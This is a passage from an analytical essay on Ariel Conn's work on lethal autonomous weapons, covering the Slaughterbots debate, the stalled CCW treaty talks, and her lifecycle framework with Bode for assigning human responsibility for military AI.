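Abdul Rahim pointed out that the CCW covers only armed conflict, and she expected the weapons to spread from armies to police forces. Human rights law allows the police to kill only when someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, which is a stricter test than the laws of war apply. Officers must first negotiate, then use lesser force, and shoot only as a last resort. She doubted that a machine could manage this escalation. Even if one could, she thought it would violate human dignity, because it would decide whether someone dies without being able to appreciate the value of a life. That objection would apply however accurate the weapons became. But an artillery shell can't appreciate the value of a life either, so the objection has to rest on who chose the target.

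Docherty focused on the law of war. She questioned whether an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, or judge whether the harm to civilians would outweigh the military gain. She also thought it would fail the Martens Clause, a provision that sets a moral minimum for warfare, and that nobody would be held accountable for its crimes. She found these objections more persuasive together than separately, because a technical fix for the legal problem would leave the moral one, and solving that would still leave the question of who is accountable. Conn liked this argument, and said the length of the list of objections, which FLI had started with over a hundred, was among the things that disturbed her most. The number matters less than Conn suggested, since many of the objections assume that the weapons will spread or go wrong. Docherty's case is better because refuting one of her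 objections wouldn't refute all the others.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critic

FLI made its best-known argument in the film *Slaughterbots*, which it released with Stuart Russell in November 2017 to coincide with the first meeting of the CCW's expert group on the subject. In the eight-minute film, the head of a fictional company demonstrates a biscuit-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the victim's forehead and fires a small charge into the brain. Swarms of these drones soon kill people for their politics. According to Davey, the film had about 60 million views by April 2018.

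Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked the film that December in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that it "fails miserably" as a substantive argument for a ban (extract on the CNAS site, 2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

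Conn, Russell, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. Scharre thanked them for a "thorough, point-by-point reply" in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Conn and FLI later addressed the same four points in Geneva, so their arguments there can be compared with his.

FLI replied that an arms race would lead to mass production, and events have partly supported this. Choussat (2026) writes that drone strikes cause 80% of the casualties in Ukraine, and that $500 drones are making much older equipment obsolete. But people still steer most military drones, and armies have not used them as the weapons of mass destruction that Scharre had in mind.

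Scharre thought the film's picture of helpless victims was a "farce". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or ensnare small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Conn's comparison with hacking is the natural reply, and the war in Ukraine supports both Scharre and Conn. According to Choussat, jamming, guns, nets and interceptors stop all but a few drones, and those few do the damage. If an attacker spent $500,000 on 1,000 drones and the defence stopped 99% of them, ten would still get through, which is enough for an assassination but far from mass destruction. Because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, it also gives armies a strong reason to build drones that need no pilot.

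Scharre's point about terrorists is the hardest for FLI to answer. He agreed that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and thought the technology "already too ubiquitous to stop". A treaty would not change that. FLI's comparison with the Kalashnikov concerns factory-made weapons that leak from armies. A ban on production might help with those, unless governments can guard their stocks as well as Scharre believed.

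The two sides disagreed least about large attacks. In the rejoinder, Scharre (2018) described 13 homemade drones that had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and three remote-controlled boats used against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He expected the kinds of groups behind these attacks to launch larger ones, with more autonomous drones and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". So far the evidence supports his view on scale and Conn's on assassination, the use that worried her most.

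### Is existing law enough?

The governments that oppose a treaty rely more on a legal argument than on doubts about the film. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, and commanders must obey them. In 2021, the United States called for a "non-binding code of conduct" (Russell, 2022). Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that in 2026 the United States still largely favoured letting each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war.

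Conn asked Docherty why anyone should ban a weapon that may already be illegal. Docherty replied that the laws of war mostly govern how armies use weapons, whereas a treaty could also prohibit developing and producing them. A treaty would also settle disputes over interpretation and, by stigmatising the weapon, influence even countries that refused to join. This is a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, but it does not address CNAS's hope that autonomy might spare civilians. FLI's position allows for some of that benefit. For example, software that could only call off attacks, such as when it detected a child near the target, would leave a person to choose whom to strike.

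CNAS opposed a ban, but its position on human control was close to the campaigners'. It told the CCW that people must have enough information and time to judge whether an attack is lawful, and must be able to stop it when circumstances change. Those conditions are much like Docherty's, although CNAS added that they do not require real-time supervision. The two sides disagreed more about whether a treaty should include such limits.

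The CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 was the latest chance to do so. A coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. France had been one of the five that refused in April 2018. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

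States therefore have until 2028 to work out an instrument that may or may not be binding, and any of them can still veto it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called it an "empty agreement". Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to ban them. Russia and the United States would probably stay out of such a treaty, so its effect on them would depend on the stigma Docherty described to Conn.

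## How did her work on military AI change after she left FLI?

At FLI, Conn argued that states should ban autonomous weapons. After she left in 2019, she focused mainly on who should be held responsible for what a military AI system does, including people who finished working on it years before anyone used it.

Conn did much of this work at the IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of a professional body for engineers. In 2020 the association convened an independent group of experts on autonomous weapons, which Conn joined. She now heads its successor, a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems. Since leaving the Future of Life Institute, she has also co-founded TANGO Future, where she is president, and she runs a consultancy, Mag10. She teaches computing ethics at the University of Colorado, Boulder, according to the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human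 Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit she worked on.

The expert group's 2021 report covered the ethical and technical challenges of developing, using and governing autonomous weapons. Conn and Bode (2025) cite it in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* on two problems. Lawyers and diplomats may not know how the technology works, and engineers may not know the laws of war. Armies also have no common standards for testing AI systems. A related article in IEEE Spectrum, *How Can We Make Sure Autonomous Weapons Are Used Responsibly?* (2022), says that if engineers cannot make such weapons do what people expect, it is probably unlawful to let them decide to take a life.

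### Responsibility before the moment of use

Conn wrote the 2025 paper with Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark. They start from a question common in debates on military AI: if a system misidentifies a target and uses force against a civilian, who is responsible? They think this wording hides people, because it describes the mistake as the machine's and mentions humans only when someone has to take the blame. Conn and Bode prefer to ask what happens if a person permits the use of a system that then harms civilians, and who was responsible for that system at each earlier stage. They concede that better wording may not settle the hardest disputes, such as how much human control is enough.

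They then argue that states wrote the laws of war for weapons whose effects a commander can predict. When such a weapon does unintended harm, Conn and Bode assume that the user made a mistake, that somebody built or bought a faulty weapon, or that something had damaged it. Investigators should nearly always be able to find the person responsible.

Automation makes weapons harder to predict even without AI. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems with automated functions, some of which can detect targets and fire without further human input, and such systems have shot down airliners and hit their own side. AI makes this worse because it doesn't process information as people do, so people struggle to predict when it will fail. Armies also want to use AI in places where communications break down, so nobody could call off an attack there.

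People have the least control over an AI weapon at the moment of use. They have more control earlier, when they choose what to build, how to test it and whether to buy it. Conn and Bode conclude that people should be held responsible for those decisions too. They still hold political and military leaders responsible for the use of force, but point out that a commander's judgment relies on what developers and testers learned and recorded.

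This is convincing about faults that run through a whole design, but less so about a particular attack, because a designer influences which mistakes a weapon tends to make but does not choose whom it attacks. Control over the design therefore can't replace meaningful human control over the use of force. Conn and Bode blur this difference when they write that armies are unlikely ever to develop a system without any human control throughout its lifecycle. That is true because people have to build the system, but the campaigners in Geneva fear weapons that select their targets after launch.

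Conn and Bode also say that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires tests for predictability. It actually requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law while they are studying, developing or acquiring it. This helps their argument, because existing law already imposes a duty long before anyone fires the weapon, but that duty falls on the state, not individual engineers or buyers.

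### Nine stages

The first of the paper's three main recommendations is to adopt IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper by Conn's research group. It divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages:

1. Before development, when people address general legal and ethical concerns, justify the system and set its requirements
2. Research and development
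3. Procurement and acquisition
4. Testing and evaluation
5. Education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic considerations
7. Command and control of operations
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Five activities continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, the transfer of responsibility and knowledge, training, testing and maintenance, and risk assessment. Conn and Bode consider these activities, together with stages 1 and 5, the most important for establishing who is responsible.

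At stage 5 they would ask whether users have had enough training on the interface, can follow the form and speed in which it presents information, and understand the system's limits. If not, and something goes wrong, they think it may be unreasonable to blame the operator "or even the commander", and responsibility may have to move to people at earlier stages. This is fair to an operator who was given a bad machine. But it also gives commanders a better excuse the less they learn about a weapon, so a commander who never asked about its limits should be held accountable for not asking.

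Others have since used much the same stages. The AutoPractices Project, which Bode led, organized advice from 49 specialists around them. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, gave a nearly identical list in a 2025 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project. But Shanahan was also one of the 49 specialists, so this shows interest within a small circle but doesn't show that armies have adopted the framework.

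### Policy knots and Human Readiness Levels

The second recommendation is to consider "policy knots", an idea from research on social computing. Policy, design and everyday practice shape one another, so policymakers, engineers and users should stay in contact while a system develops. For example, a rule might require an operator to approve every target, and the designers might add a button for this. If targets arrive every ten seconds, operators will press the button without thinking, and policymakers need to hear about it so they can limit the speed. Conn and Bode want testers to flag systems that turn people into button pushers. They do not explain who should bring the three groups together or settle their disagreements.

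The third recommendation, Human Readiness Levels, is more concrete. The idea dates from 2010, and standards bodies published the current scale in 2021. The Stinger anti-aircraft missile shows why engineers wanted such a scale. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* (2022), the US Army designed the missile to hit 60% of incoming aircraft, but with soldiers firing it, the original design would have hit only 30%. Among other problems, it took 18 steps to fire.

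The scale runs from 1 to 9 and accompanies the older Technology Readiness Levels, which rate how mature the technology is. Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield describe each level in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*. At level 1, researchers have only explored in broad terms what a proposed technology would mean for people. At level 5, users from outside the design team try prototypes in simulations of part of their job. At level 9, the intended users operate the finished system in real missions, while someone continues to monitor how well the users and system perform together. A weapon at technology level 8 but human level 3 might work well for its engineers and still be unfit for soldiers. The scale rates the system, so a tired or badly prepared soldier does not lower the score.

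The US Defense Department adopted the scale on 1 August 2025. In the department's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), an official calls the lack of such a measure "a critical gap". Adoption alone does not require every weapons programme to use the scale. Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, expects it to reach companies through their contracts, as Marjorie Censer reported in the magazine Aerospace America in 2026.

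Conn and Bode call the Human Readiness Level scale a "proven framework" but cite only initial research suggesting that it makes developers pay more attention to users. Handley and colleagues describe a US Army software project as an initial success and say more research could clarify the benefits. Engineers also designed the scale for systems in general. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts it for AI by adding two tests at every level, one of the model and its data and one of how people understand and use the model. The paper's example is a program that ranks repair jobs, where mistakes matter far less than in targeting.

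### Who answers for an overturned ambulance?

Suppose an army uses a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. Its software recognises upright vehicles well but often fails on overturned ones, like the programs in the Auburn study that FLI cited in Geneva. After a bombardment, the drone mistakes an overturned ambulance for an armoured carrier and destroys it.

The officers who wrote the requirements could have prevented this at stage 1 by asking for software that copes with overturned vehicles. At stage 2, the developers could have noticed that nearly all the vehicles in their training pictures were upright. The AutoPractices Project advises developers to record such limits and make sure people read the record. At stage 3, the buyers could have asked the manufacturer how well the software did on vehicles in different positions.

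The testers at stage 4 had the best chance of seeing the problem, but an average could have misled them. Say they used 10,000 pictures, 50 of them showing overturned vehicles, and the software got 98% of the upright vehicles right but only 20% of the overturned ones. Its overall score would be 97.6%, which looks excellent. In a bombed street where one vehicle in ten lies on its side, the score would fall to 90.2%, and about four in five of the mistakes would involve overturned vehicles. The testers would have seen this only if they had scored those vehicles separately.

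At stage 5, trainers could have taught operators about this blind spot. Political leaders at stage 6 could have ruled out using the drone in bombarded towns, and commanders at stages 7 and 8 could have kept it out of those towns, but only if someone had told them about the weakness. At stage 9, reviewers could find the cause in the drone's records and withdraw the drone until engineers had fixed and retested it. If they left it in service and it destroyed a second ambulance, they would have much less excuse than anyone had the first time.

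Responsibility for the first ambulance depends on who knew what. If the commander had read a test report describing the weakness and sent the drone anyway, the commander should answer. If the report never reached the commander, whoever failed to pass it on should answer. If nobody tested overturned vehicles, the testers and the officers who accepted their work are to blame. The manufacturer may also be liable. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), Brendan Walker-Munro and Zena Assaad propose a chain of responsibility in which handing a system over to the military does not end liability for safety defects.

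These people would not all face the same consequences. Conn and Bode define responsibility as legal responsibility, either a state's for a wrongful act or a person's for a war crime. But *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes that criminal responsibility requires proof of a mental element. A tester who skips a test is usually just careless, so they are more likely to face what Conn and Bode call accountability, which means having to answer for a decision, perhaps through dismissal or a lawsuit. Conn and Bode accept that states may need new laws to cover people involved in the early stages, but do not propose any.

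The state that used the drone might be easier to hold responsible, because the victims' government would not have to show which official was at fault. Legal scholars have written much less about state responsibility than about individual responsibility, according to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*.

### Shared blame and unforeseen uses

If a dozen people could have caught a fault, each can blame the others. Conn and Bode propose making someone responsible at every stage and documenting each transfer of responsibility and knowledge. An investigator could then check whether the testers did what they had signed for, without having to divide the blame for the whole disaster.

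Separate duties would also make the disaster less likely. Suppose each of seven teams has an even chance of noticing the problem with overturned vehicles. The chance that every team misses it is 1 in 128 if they all check independently, but 1 in 2 if six of them assume that the seventh has checked.

Thorough records take time, however. Conn and Bode had raised this problem in a scenario about a swarm of underwater drones, which they wrote for a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The audience had to choose how developers would keep records. They could document every design choice and test result, with senior people signing at each handover, which slowed the work significantly, or team leaders could decide how much to write down, which made development faster. The 2025 paper recommends clear documentation throughout but does not discuss the delay, which an army at war may be unwilling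 to accept.

A harder objection is that people at the early stages cannot foresee every use. *Meaningful human command* (2023) summarises the usual conditions for blame, which require that a person has the knowledge and ability to make a decision and can reasonably foresee its consequences. Conn and Bode acknowledge that some AI developers at stage 1 may not expect their programs to end up in weapons. They suggest starting risk assessments and contact with policymakers at that stage, but a researcher who writes vehicle-recognition software for traffic cameras has no reason to join a discussion about drones. It makes more sense to hold the company that later puts the software into a drone responsible for checking it again. The makers of the drone in the example would have a weaker excuse, because the Auburn researchers had already published their findings about overturned vehicles.

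Foresight is even harder if a system changes after testing. Another choice in the Seoul scenario was whether to let an operator tell the swarm during a mission that an unfamiliar object was harmless, so that the drones would stop asking about such objects from then on. The alternative was to send every such change back for testing first. The first option would save time, but the testers could no longer vouch for the system, and one operator's mistake would spread to the whole swarm. Yalim and Handley also list continuous learning as one difficulty in applying readiness levels to AI.

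### Could good procedures make bad weapons acceptable?

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. From that point of view, the lifecycle framework could do harm. An army could train its operators, test its weapon carefully and keep excellent records, but still field a drone that selects people to kill, and the records might make the drone easier to justify.

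Bode has since given a similar warning in a June 2026 article that Conn did not co-write. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that lifecycle language can turn into a checklist that makes governance look responsible without restraining harmful uses. They want people to ask whether to use a system at all before asking how to use it responsibly. Their remedy, which is close to Conn and Bode's, is to keep records from the planning stage onwards so that investigators can connect what happened in the field with earlier decisions. But records can restrain an army only if someone outside the project has the power to read them and stop it.

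Conn and Bode leave room for rejecting a weapon, since stage 1 requires a rationale for building it. The AutoPractices Project says more explicitly that a system that fails its tests may have to stay out of use. Neither rules out a weapon that works as its makers intended. FLI's call for a ban had covered such weapons, but the 2025 paper takes no position on a ban. It ends by proposing a shift from asking whether human control exists to asking what it looks like across the whole lifecycle. The framework could apply to whatever weapons a treaty allowed, but Conn and Bode do not say which ones a treaty should forbid.
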